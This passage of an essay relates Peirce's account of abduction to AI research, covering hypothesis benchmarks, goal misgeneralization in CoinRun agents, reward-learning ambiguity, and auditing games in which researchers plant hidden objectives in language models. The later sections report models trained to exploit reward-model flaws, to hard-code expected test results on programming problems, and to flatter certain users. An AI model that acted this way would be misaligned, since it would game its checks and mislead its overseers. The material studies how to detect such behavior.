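| Reverse the digits | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Divide the number by itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Distinct predictions** | **1** | **1** | **2** |

This set makes an average of 4/3 distinct predictions per input. The average would be 1 if all three rules always agreed and 3 if no two ever agreed. The last two rules count as the same hypothesis on these inputs, although an input of 0 would separate them because 0/0 is undefined. Peirce, as a pragmatist, would likewise count hypotheses by their conceivable effects.

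In a study by He and colleagues, nine models wrote 50,340 hypotheses for 1,500 problems. Only 35 percent of the hypotheses were consistent with the examples, and the figure was about 20 percent for models with around 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models did not reliably write more diverse sets of hypotheses. The researchers also tested the consistent hypotheses on further examples, and concluded that scoring against a single answer marks around 80 percent of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong.

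That figure is a fair reason to criticize such scoring as a measure of forming hypotheses. Still, a program that fits two examples and fails a third is a reasonable guess, but the third example refutes it, so anyone who wants to know which rule is true should reject it.

A bigger problem is that the diversity score rewards arbitrary differences. The rule "answer 1 up to 500, and 7 above that" fits the three examples and makes new predictions, but trillions of similar rules are possible. Peirce's physicist succeeds largely by never considering explanations that involve the dowager empress, yet this score would give the physicist credit for one if it led to a different prediction. GEAR therefore measures the inventive side of what Peirce called insight but not the restrictive side. He and colleagues found some evidence that the scores are useful, since hypotheses with higher overall scores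 were usually more likely to pass hidden tests, though this advantage shrank as the number of tests grew.

### A counterexample that was easy to check

A model may also do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the test items or close variants of them. Ruling this out requires a problem whose answer nobody had written down.

The Jacobian conjecture was such a problem. It concerns maps that use polynomials to move points in space. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is not zero at a point, the map does not fold or crush the space around it. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map always reverses the first. As Monash Lens explained in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, it is easy to find a map with a constant nonzero determinant, or a map that sends two points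 to the same place, but refuting the conjecture took a map with both properties. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional example that he had found with the company's model Fable 5.

The mathematician Terence Tao gave the formulas in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. They are short enough to check by hand at two points.

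| Coordinate of the output | Formula, where u = 1 + xy | At (0, 0, −1/4) | At (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | u³z + y²u(1 + 3u) | −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
| Second | y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u) | 0 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 |
| Third | 2x − 3x²y − x³z | 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The determinant takes more algebra to compute, but it is −2 everywhere. Tao called this an "extremely quick verification". Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the map with the proof software Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

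The map was hard to find. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three such polynomials give only 360 to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation of the map only after it was found.

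The counterexample does not explain a surprising fact, so it is not an abduction in Peirce's sense. He would probably have compared it to the extra line in a geometrical proof. The counterexample does show that a model can help find something that its training data could not have contained. It is less clear how much of the work the model did. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map, but the details of the prompts were not public in July. Checking a candidate was also easy and conclusive, so bad candidates wasted little effort. A physicist whose experiments take years cannot test nearly as many.

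### Mechanized guessing or the appearance of it

A machine has helped find a map that mathematicians had missed for 87 years, which makes it hard to maintain that good hypotheses come only from genius or luck. At least part of forming hypotheses can evidently be mechanized, but that doesn't mean anyone now has a method for it. The developers of language models have reproduced insight without explaining it, because nobody can extract from a model's billions of numbers a rule for having good ideas that a scientist could follow. The model also learned from texts that record what generations of inquirers found out, so it has something like an instinct for hypotheses, in Peirce's broad sense of "instinct", which includes training and tradition.

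In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) deny that language models perform abduction at all. In one example, a user writes that Alice found Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilled cup of coffee. The model replies that Bob may have slipped or fainted, and that slipping seems plausible. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model is only continuing the text as people usually would, and that its output looks like abduction because its training data is full of people's explanations. They say it has no grasp of truth and cannot check whether Bob slipped.

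The point about checking does not count against abduction as the late Peirce understood it, because his inquirer does not verify anything at that stage either. Floridi and colleagues write that abduction supplies candidates for later testing, and that language models seem to do only this first part, which is abduction on the generative reading. Their criticism is stronger against a model that declares one explanation the most likely. They call the tendency to offer an explanation even when none is justified "over-abduction", and on the justificatory reading it is a fault.

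Their main argument is that the process of predicting words from learned associations is purely statistical inference, not abduction. They add that good scores often reflect familiar examples in the training data. The Jacobian counterexample is hard to explain this way, though they do allow that models can recombine what they have learned in new ways. They also say that adding an "abduction engine" to a future model would only reinforce their point, because it would mean that ordinary models need one. This makes their thesis hard to test, because they can say that an ordinary model that succeeds only appears to perform abduction, and can credit an augmented model's success to the engine.

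### Who controls the reasoning

Floridi and colleagues conclude that a language model, in Peirce's terms, has only "habit" and no "logical energy". Peirce's demand that reasoning be self-controlled supports this view better than the lack of verification does. But Peirce also said that self-control "originates nothing", and he did not control how the idea of the governor came to him, so a lack of control would disqualify his guess as well as the model's. Kapitan and McKaughan accept that a person's uncontrolled guess is not yet an inference, and for them a machine that generates hypotheses does only what comes before the inference.

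Mohammadian holds that a guess can belong to an inference if the reasoner deliberately brings the facts together beforehand and judges the idea afterwards. For a machine, the relevant question is therefore what does the judging. In GEAR, the researchers' software did it, discarding inconsistent programs and determining when to stop. The researchers also used the scores to train models, which raised one small model's share of consistent hypotheses from 0.2 to 2.0 percent. This training changed the model's habits, but the researchers controlled the change.

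Many newer models write out intermediate steps in which they propose an idea, criticize it and sometimes drop it. Floridi and colleagues reply that these steps are still word prediction. That is true, but it describes how the criticism arises, while Peirce's standard depends on whether the criticism controls what the reasoner then adopts.

There is some evidence that the reason a language model gives for a choice often does not guide that choice. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models optimize compilers and tune machine learning settings, and explain their choices. In one domain, the models could observe little of what determined the outcome, and their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. In the other, they could observe much more, and their explanations were correct 30 points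 more often than their actions succeeded. The explanations were coherent in both domains, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the stated reason guided the choice.

People also act on reasons they cannot state, as Peirce did when he picked out the thief among the waiters. By his own strict standard, that was not reasoning. A fair test would treat people and machines alike. It could let them settle on a hypothesis, give them a fact that rules it out, and check whether they change their next experiment as well as their explanation.

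## What each reading tells someone guessing the goal of a trained AI system

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain results, and changes to earn more of it. Engineers choose what to reward but do not directly choose what the agent ends up pursuing. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, training does not favor the one the engineers intended. The difference appears only later, in a situation where the goals call for different actions. Explaining what the agent does there requires a goal hypothesis, a statement of what a trained AI system is pursuing.

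The researchers who study this problem do not present their work as part of the dispute about Peirce. Both the matching of their steps to the readings of abduction and the judgments below about how much each reading helps are therefore inferences from what they did.

### The coin at the end of the level

Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced the video game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward.

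Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated game levels, each with a coin at the right end, next to a wall. When the team then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided monsters and pits competently, whereas agents that had merely failed to learn the game would have fallen into the pits. The paper calls this behavior goal misgeneralization because the agents used their skill for something other than getting the coin.

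Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lies on the way.

With so many levels, the 3.6-point gap is about twelve standard errors, so it is not due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also showed the agent, with the coin behind it, jumping endlessly against the right wall. This behavior is good evidence against a strong interest in the coin, though a slight interest could also add a few points.

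A small change in training largely fixes the agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. The proportion of training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong goal must differ varies a good deal from game to game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three maze games in which the two goals usually coincide. With ordinary training, the agents in two of the games kept pursuing the wrong goal until the goals differed in about 10 percent of the training levels, while 1 percent was enough in the third.

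### From the missed coin to a list of goals

The surprising fact is that a competent agent runs past the coin, the only thing that ever earned it a reward. At least three goals would make this a matter of course: reaching the right end of the level, moving right, and reaching a wall. All three satisfy the 1903 schema, and moving the coin again will not distinguish them, because the agent would run past it under all three.

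Langosco and colleagues considered that the agent might want to reach the wall at the end of the level, a rival to their own hypothesis, and looked for a test that would distinguish the two. They made the wall permeable. An agent that wants to be at the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right.

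| Goal hypothesis | Coin away from the end | Permeable end wall | Route to the end first leads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | No clear prediction | Follows the route if the coin is on it |
| Reach a wall | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall | Goes left, then right |
| Reach the right end | Runs past the coin | Continues if there is ground beyond | Goes left, then right |
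| Move right | Runs past the coin | Continues | Gets stuck |
| Result | Usually ran past the coin | Continued 114 times out of 114 | Not part of the experiment |

The last test in the table is an obvious next step, because the permeable wall does not distinguish "move right" from "reach the right end". If the only way to the end starts with a detour to the left, an agent that only moves right will get stuck, while one trying to reach the end will take the detour.

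Both tests need only an edited level and an existing agent, whereas training a new agent took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on a graphics processor. By Peirce's economy of research, one should therefore make the wall permeable before running any experiment that requires retraining, even if one thinks the wall is an unlikely goal.

Langosco and colleagues also studied the agent's critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, alongside its actor, which chooses the moves. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from various stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, but the actor kept going.

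So "reach a wall" is a fairly good description of what the critic valued but a bad one of what the actor did. Someone who examined only the critic would have found direct evidence, from inside the agent, for a goal that its behavior refutes. Asking "What is the agent's goal?" assumes that the agent has exactly one, which was false here.

By Harman's standard, it is still too early to accept "move right". After these tests, we can reject the coin and the wall as what the actor pursues, but we can't reject the right end. Langosco and colleagues wrote that other objectives might also explain the behavior, and that for their purposes it was enough to show that a plausible objective exists.

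### Ranking a given set of goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring a goal from behavior. It starts from recorded behavior and looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing an agent might do. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead uses a reward function to produce behavior. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the inverse task as taking a given family of reward functions, which differ in their parameters, and looking for the parameters that best explain what an expert did.

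This is inference to the best explanation from a fixed list of candidates. Suppose the family has one term for getting the coin and another for distance covered to the right. The algorithm can weigh these two terms, but no amount of data will lead it to infer a goal involving a wall, because the family has no term for one.

A common way of scoring the candidates assumes that the agent usually, but not always, does what earns it more reward. The probability of a run, or trajectory, is then

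P(trajectory | R) ∝ exp(β R(trajectory)).

Here R(trajectory) is the total reward the run would earn if R were the agent's reward function, and β measures how reliably the agent prefers better runs. The agent chooses at random when β is zero and almost always chooses the best run when β is very large.

Suppose each level allows only two runs, one that stops at the coin and one that passes it and goes to the right end. If the goal is the coin, the first run earns 1 and the second earns 0. Let β be about 2.2, so exp(β) is 9. The agent then stops at the coin with probability 9/10 and passes it with probability 1/10. If the goal is the right end, these probabilities are reversed. Now suppose the agent passes the coin in nine levels out of ten.

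| Goal hypothesis | Probability of passing the coin | Probability of the ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0.1 | 0.1⁹ × 0.9 = 0.0000000009 |
| Reach the right end | 0.9 | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 |
| Reach a wall | 0.9 | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 |

The runs favor the right end over the coin by 9⁸, or about 43 million to one. Someone who lists only these two goals, and considers them equally likely at first, will be more than 99.99999 percent sure of the right end after seeing the runs. If the wall had been on the list with the same starting probability, the right end would get only about 50 percent. A million more levels of the same kind would not change that figure, since the right end and the wall predict the same runs. But a single run through a permeable wall favors "move right" over "reach a wall" by nine to one if the same probabilities apply, and three such runs by 729 to one.

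The figure of 43 million also depends on the ten levels being independent pieces of evidence. Langosco and colleagues mention that the agent may want the coin but be able to recognize it only next to a wall. It would then miss the coin in level after level for the same reason, and the ten levels would provide little more evidence than one.

The formula also doesn't consider the possibility that the agent has no goal. In a simple world of 20 by 20 squares, Langosco and colleagues compared the explanation that a path came from an agent trying to reach some square with the explanation that it came from a "device", which follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. The paths they constructed to lead to the goal's former location were about 8 million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The researchers gave paths that wandered at random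 a 7 percent chance of coming from an agent with a goal.

This comparison worked well partly because every possible goal was a square, so the researchers could list them all. They admitted that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

### What behavior leaves open

Adding the wall to the list does not solve the general problem, because even a complete record of behavior fits many reward functions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, this set always includes the function that gives zero reward for everything, which makes all behavior equally good.

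A reward function that is zero everywhere is a very poor explanation of behavior because it makes no behavior more expected than any other. Early algorithms avoided it by selecting the reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The researchers had to supply this standard for a good explanation, since it was not in the data.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what remains open for several kinds of data, even if the data are unlimited. One kind of ambiguity is called potential shaping. One picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states in which the game is over. For a step from state s to state s′, one then adds

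γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

For example, let Φ be the character's distance from the left edge. Ignoring the discount, the agent now gains a point for each step to the right, loses one for each step to the left, and gives back the net total of these points when the game ends. The additions cancel out over a whole game, so the best way to play stays the same. A person reading this reward function might conclude that the agent wants to move right, but the function describes an agent that wants only the coin equally well. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what a perfect player does, but it makes the formula an unreliable guide to the agent's goal.

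Ambiguity about chance outcomes is more dangerous. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both states has the same average as a reward of 2 in the first and 0 in the second, so both reward functions fit the same behavior. If the agent then moves to an environment where the first state comes up 90 percent of the time, the averages become 1 and 1.8. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for data with this ambiguity, the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. The result requires reward functions that depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

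Every CoinRun training level had the coin at the right end, so even a complete record of training contains no information about what the agent would do with a coin in the middle. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and gives a general proof that training in such an environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its goal than a flawless one. If an agent always chooses the best action, an observer learns only which action that is, but if it follows the exponential formula, the frequency of its mistakes also shows how much worse the other actions are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, likewise found a way to resolve the ambiguity about the goal for agents that randomize in a known way. Skalse and colleagues add that observing an agent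 in several environments can narrow the possibilities further.

All this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described an agent by a reward function and a planner that converts it into behavior. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. The CoinRun agent could want the coin and have a planner that always goes right. It could also want to avoid the right end and have a planner that reliably picks the worst available action.

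Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward function does not solve the problem. A planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behavior, combined with a reward of zero, is about as simple as any combination can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function produces the same behavior and adds almost no complexity. So simplicity, one of the virtues Lipton recommended for choosing between explanations, does not even determine whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it. Their argument depends on measuring complexity in a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

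Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, but their argument also applies to trained agents. The reversed combination does no harm if one only wants to predict what an agent will do, because it makes the same predictions everywhere. The difference matters when somebody improves the agent's planning, because a better planner would take the agent toward the right end under one description and away from it under the other. To choose between the descriptions, one has to make an assumption about the agent's competence. Langosco and colleagues did this when they took their agent's skill at avoiding obstacles as a sign that it was doing what it was trying to do.

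Sometimes one can avoid the choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) looks for the set of actions an agent might take, given what we don't know about its picture of the world. If none of those actions is dangerous, it matters less which picture the agent has.

### Programs that write the candidates

In most inverse reinforcement learning, people decide which reward functions to consider. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write them instead, as short Python programs. The model received recordings of an expert doing a task and of an agent acting at random, but no description of the task.

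The method has three phases. The language model first writes a set of reward functions that should give high values to what the expert does and low values to everything else. The software then scores each function, shows the model some cases where it failed, prompts it to revise the function, and keeps only the best versions. Finally, the software trains a new agent on the best function and adds that agent's runs to the examples of what the expert would not do, so that the next round of functions must give those runs low values too. Sapora and colleagues used the last phase for simulated walking robots, but not for the mazes or phone apps they also tried.

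In the mazes, eight recordings of the expert were enough for the functions to separate expert behavior from other behavior perfectly, even in new recordings. For most tasks, agents trained on these functions did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But in one task, where the agent had to open a matching door, they succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for agents trained on the true reward. The model may still have identified the goal correctly, because a reward function can describe a goal correctly and still give an agent too little guidance toward it.

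GRACE generates goal hypotheses automatically, in a form a person can read. It ranks them by how well they fit the recordings, not by the resources needed to test them, so the ranking is closer to IBE than to the pursuit reading. The third phase is a form of testing. But given only recordings from CoinRun's training levels, the method would give both "get the coin" and "reach the right end" perfect scores. Training a new agent on each function would not distinguish them, since in those levels both agents would run to the same place. The method needs recordings of situations in which the two goals lead to different behavior. Sapora and colleagues also worked with experts who were doing the intended task, whereas an auditor would have to use the suspect agent's own runs as the demonstrations.

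Armstrong and colleagues put their algorithm, ACE, in that kind of situation. ACE learned which images went with a reward in the training levels. It was then given images from 50 new levels with the coin in random places, but no information about rewards there. From the differences it produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a picture representing each function and chose the one for the coin. An agent trained further on that function got the coin in 71.70 percent of the test levels, up from 59.13 percent before. An agent that tried to satisfy both functions got it in 65.42 percent.

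This is an impressive use of a single human answer, but one answer was enough only because the list had two entries, including the intended goal. ACE is proprietary, so others cannot study how it produced those two.

Other programs infer the goals of people or simulated characters. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers supply a list of possible goals and a language model only scores them. When the first action fits every goal on the list, the model sensibly gives them all the same score. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the language model proposes what someone may prefer, and the program then updates the probabilities after each action. *AutoToM* (2025) adds a step that removes spurious proposals before the calculation. The method in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language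 for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) adds and drops hypotheses as a conversation goes on, which comes closest to Peirce's account of returning to abduction when a prediction fails. All but the first program depend on the language model to propose the right goal.

### Using the readings to guess a goal

The generative reading focuses on the moment when someone thought of the wall as a possible goal. If no one had, no one would have made the wall permeable, and ten thousand more runs past the coin would have seemed to settle the matter. But this reading gives an auditor little help in thinking of the next possible goal beyond search patterns like those Schurz described for explanations in general.

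The experiments do suggest some patterns. Langosco and colleagues expected an agent to learn goals that accompanied the reward in training and were easier to learn or achieved more often. Their agents learned to head in one direction in CoinRun, and to go to one corner of a maze where the cheese had always been in that corner during training. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys, and there were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. So an auditor can check the training environment for directions, places, visible features and useful steps that usually accompanied the reward.

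A system's training history is another source of candidate goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to go to objects of particular shapes and colors, some of them first to one object and then to another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new environments. The agents chose consistently enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and shape usually mattered more than color. An auditor should therefore list what the system was rewarded for earlier, even if the latest training had a different aim.

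The finding about shape is a less reliable guide. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so in that test it followed color rather than shape. Such regularities are reasons to include both features in the list of possible goals.

People's instinct for guessing goals is also a doubtful guide here, because the conditions are so different from those in which Peirce thought it developed. Few people would have listed in advance, for example, that the agent that collected too many keys would sometimes spend the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

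The advice from the pursuit reading is more definite once there is a list of candidate goals. An auditor should look for situations where the candidates predict different actions, and order the tests by probability and cost, as with the damp wall. In CoinRun this means editing levels before retraining agents. It also means skipping further levels of any kind where the leading candidates predict the same actions, however much data those levels would add.

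Abdel Sadek and colleagues have shown that one can sometimes find such situations without a list. Their training method uses a program, called an adversary, to look for levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score for the intended goal. If a mouse has learned to run to the corner instead of to the cheese, it will score badly on levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the adversary will select more of those levels without anybody having to think of the corner first. In that game, all versions of the method produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1 percent of the original levels separated the two goals.

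This automates part of noticing surprising facts, but it does not produce a goal hypothesis. The adversary can find levels in which the mouse fails to get the cheese, but these failures may not show whether the mouse's goal is to reach the corner, the wall beside it or something else. The method also requires a reliable score for the intended goal in unusual situations and a good estimate of the best possible score. In the game with keys and chests, a poor estimate made one version of the method do worse than ordinary training.

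An engineer who only wants the agent to collect coins may not need to identify its present goal. Placing some coins at random during training works against the right end, the wall and the direction as goals, because none of them reliably coincides with the reward any more. To do this, the engineer only has to suspect that the coin's position matters.

An auditor who must decide whether to rely on an agent as it is needs a belief about its goal, and IBE is the reading that addresses belief. But the auditor can reject only rival explanations that somebody has thought of, which is the problem of unconceived alternatives that Stanford finds in the history of science. The evidence about the CoinRun agent justifies the belief that it will keep running right in levels like those Langosco and colleagues tried, but not a prediction for a level where it must first go left to reach the right-hand end.

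## Experiments in which auditors had to find a hidden goal

Nobody chose the CoinRun agent's goal, so Langosco and colleagues could not check their guesses about it against a known answer. In an auditing game, researchers create a known answer by training a language model to have a particular goal or habit, then ask auditors who do not know what it is to find it. How often the auditors succeed depends on whether they have to think of the goal themselves, what they can inspect, and what counts as a right answer.

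### One motive behind many odd habits

Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The target model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in a reward model, an automatic scorer that stands in for human judgment during training. The investigation was open-ended, so the auditors had to come up with their own hypotheses. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026), three of four teams found the objective. With so few teams, the result is compatible with any success rate from about 20 to 99 percent, assuming every team had the same chance.

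Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the target in a later round of the game, a model whose hidden motivation led to dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An auditor who notices the chocolate has found a surprising fact. The hypothesis that the model likes chocolate would make that fact a matter of course, but it would not explain the other behaviors. To find the hidden motivation, the auditor has to consider several behaviors together and suppose that they share a cause, as in Schurz's common-cause abduction.

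An auditor can find many of a model's habits and still miss the goal that causes them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that gets a model to describe its own unusual behavior. They attached it to a replica of the model audited in the game by Marks and colleagues and asked 100 general questions. The model's answers described 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without the add-on, but none mentioned the goal of getting high scores from a reward model. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the add-on to report only one behavior per model, so its training did not cover naming a cause shared by several.

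### Automated auditors

Human auditors cannot repeat the same experiment once they know the hidden goal, which makes it hard to find out which tools help them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how to avoid this problem by using language models that plan and carry out an investigation by themselves.

One of these agents, the investigator, played the game that Marks and colleagues had devised. It could talk to the target, search the target's training data and examine the target's internal activity. Anthropic found that the last two were key to winning. In one run, the agent used a tool for examining internal activity, suspected from the results that the target recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this with a test. It found the hidden goal in only 13 percent of single runs, and one of its main weaknesses was fixating on early hypotheses.

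When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another program combine their findings, the success rate rose from 13 to 42 percent. If runs succeed independently, the chance that at least one of n runs finds the goal is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 43 percent for four runs and 75 percent for ten. So if the program combined more than about four runs, either the investigators tended to miss the goal together or the program sometimes failed to select a correct answer. Both rates may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent.

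A second agent held hundreds of conversations with test models and looked for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person then had to read many suspicious conversations to pick out the real problems.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted results that did not depend on a single target, so they trained four versions of a language model with each of 14 planted behaviors, for a total of 56 targets. Some of the behaviors, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as skepticism about AI regulation, appear only when the right topic comes up, in this case specific legislation.

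The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target without a list of possible behaviors and then had to make ten predictions. A run succeeded if a further model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the investigator receives | Success |
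|---|---|---|
| None | The target's replies to its own questions | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | The target's continuations of many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | Messages the target writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | Replies whose opening words another model has written | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automation | Only what it thinks to try itself | 34.5–35.0% |
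| Petri summaries | Reports on 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A second reply, made while pushing the target's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

In AuditBench, the investigator succeeded if the right hypothesis was among its ten predictions. It did not have to believe that hypothesis, and it was not penalized for the nine wrong ones. The benchmark therefore comes closer to testing abduction on the generative reading than on the justificatory one, although the investigator could also test its ideas along the way.

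The three best techniques helped only when an extra model wrote the prompts, 20 or 100 at a time. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Much of the improvement therefore came from trying more prompts, which can extend a list of candidates without insight.

The results also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behavior. The investigator's success rate, averaged over the tools, was 51.3 percent for the easiest of the four kinds of target and 22.2 percent for the hardest. For the hardest kind, nine of the twelve added tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

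Later tools have raised some of these scores. Shenoy and colleagues report that their add-on gave the investigator a 59 percent success rate, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues give 58 percent for automated text completion, so the improvement may be very small. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a new form of honesty steering raised success to 83–91 percent on the half of the targets that had learned their behavior from written descriptions, from 35–39 percent with the older form. A poor first version is therefore weak grounds for dismissing a type of tool. However, automated text completion had already reached 83–87 percent on the same targets.

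### Evidence without the right hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but that "generating the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities is hard". Their best example is a target that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. One tool detected internal activity related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and code, without thinking to check for this kind of cheating.

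Another target became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier conversations described this surprising fact directly, but the investigators explained it with a familiar hypothesis, sycophancy, which was wrong.

In two successful cases, a tool gave the investigator the right subject to ask about, and ordinary conversation was then enough to test the idea. One target was skeptical of AI regulation, which the investigator discovered in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. When a tool showed internal activity related to AI governance, the investigator asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. Another target praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When the investigator had this target write the user's messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how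 the target treated people from different companies, and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

Leads can also distract investigators from better ideas. Investigators that received Petri summaries found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without summaries, but they found a behavior related to animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 without summaries. Those that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as investigators without them, and half of them used their questions to check ideas from the summaries.

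Shenoy and colleagues' results suggest that investigators also fail to keep correct hypotheses that a tool has given them. Their add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 targets, or 89 percent, while the investigator using it succeeded in 59 percent of runs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a target counts toward the 89 percent even if nearly all its other descriptions were wrong. In such cases the investigator still has to work out which description to keep.

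### Is checking really the easy part?

Some of Sheshadri and colleagues' evidence that checking is easy comes from a judge that was given the planted behavior and only had to decide whether a tool's output pointed to it. That task is much easier than finding out whether a behavior is there at all.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find patterns in models in which nobody had planted anything, such as dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English. The researchers then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Among agents that relied on their own judgment, the false discovery rate (the average share of reported patterns that are false) was between 0.4 and 1. These agents formed hypotheses easily but accepted far too many false ones.

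One remedy is to require more evidence when testing more hypotheses. Madras and colleagues give each hypothesis an e-value, which one can think of as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the pattern is real. If it is not, the gambler ends up with a dollar or less on average. Suppose the auditor allows for K hypotheses and wants a false discovery rate of at most α. The auditor then accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, choosing the largest k for which

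k × (k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α.

With K = 50 and α = 0.1, a single pattern needs an e-value of at least 500 to pass, but five patterns can pass together if each has an e-value of at least 100. A slightly more powerful version of this rule brought the false discovery rate close to 0.1, but the agents reported 36 percent fewer true patterns on average.

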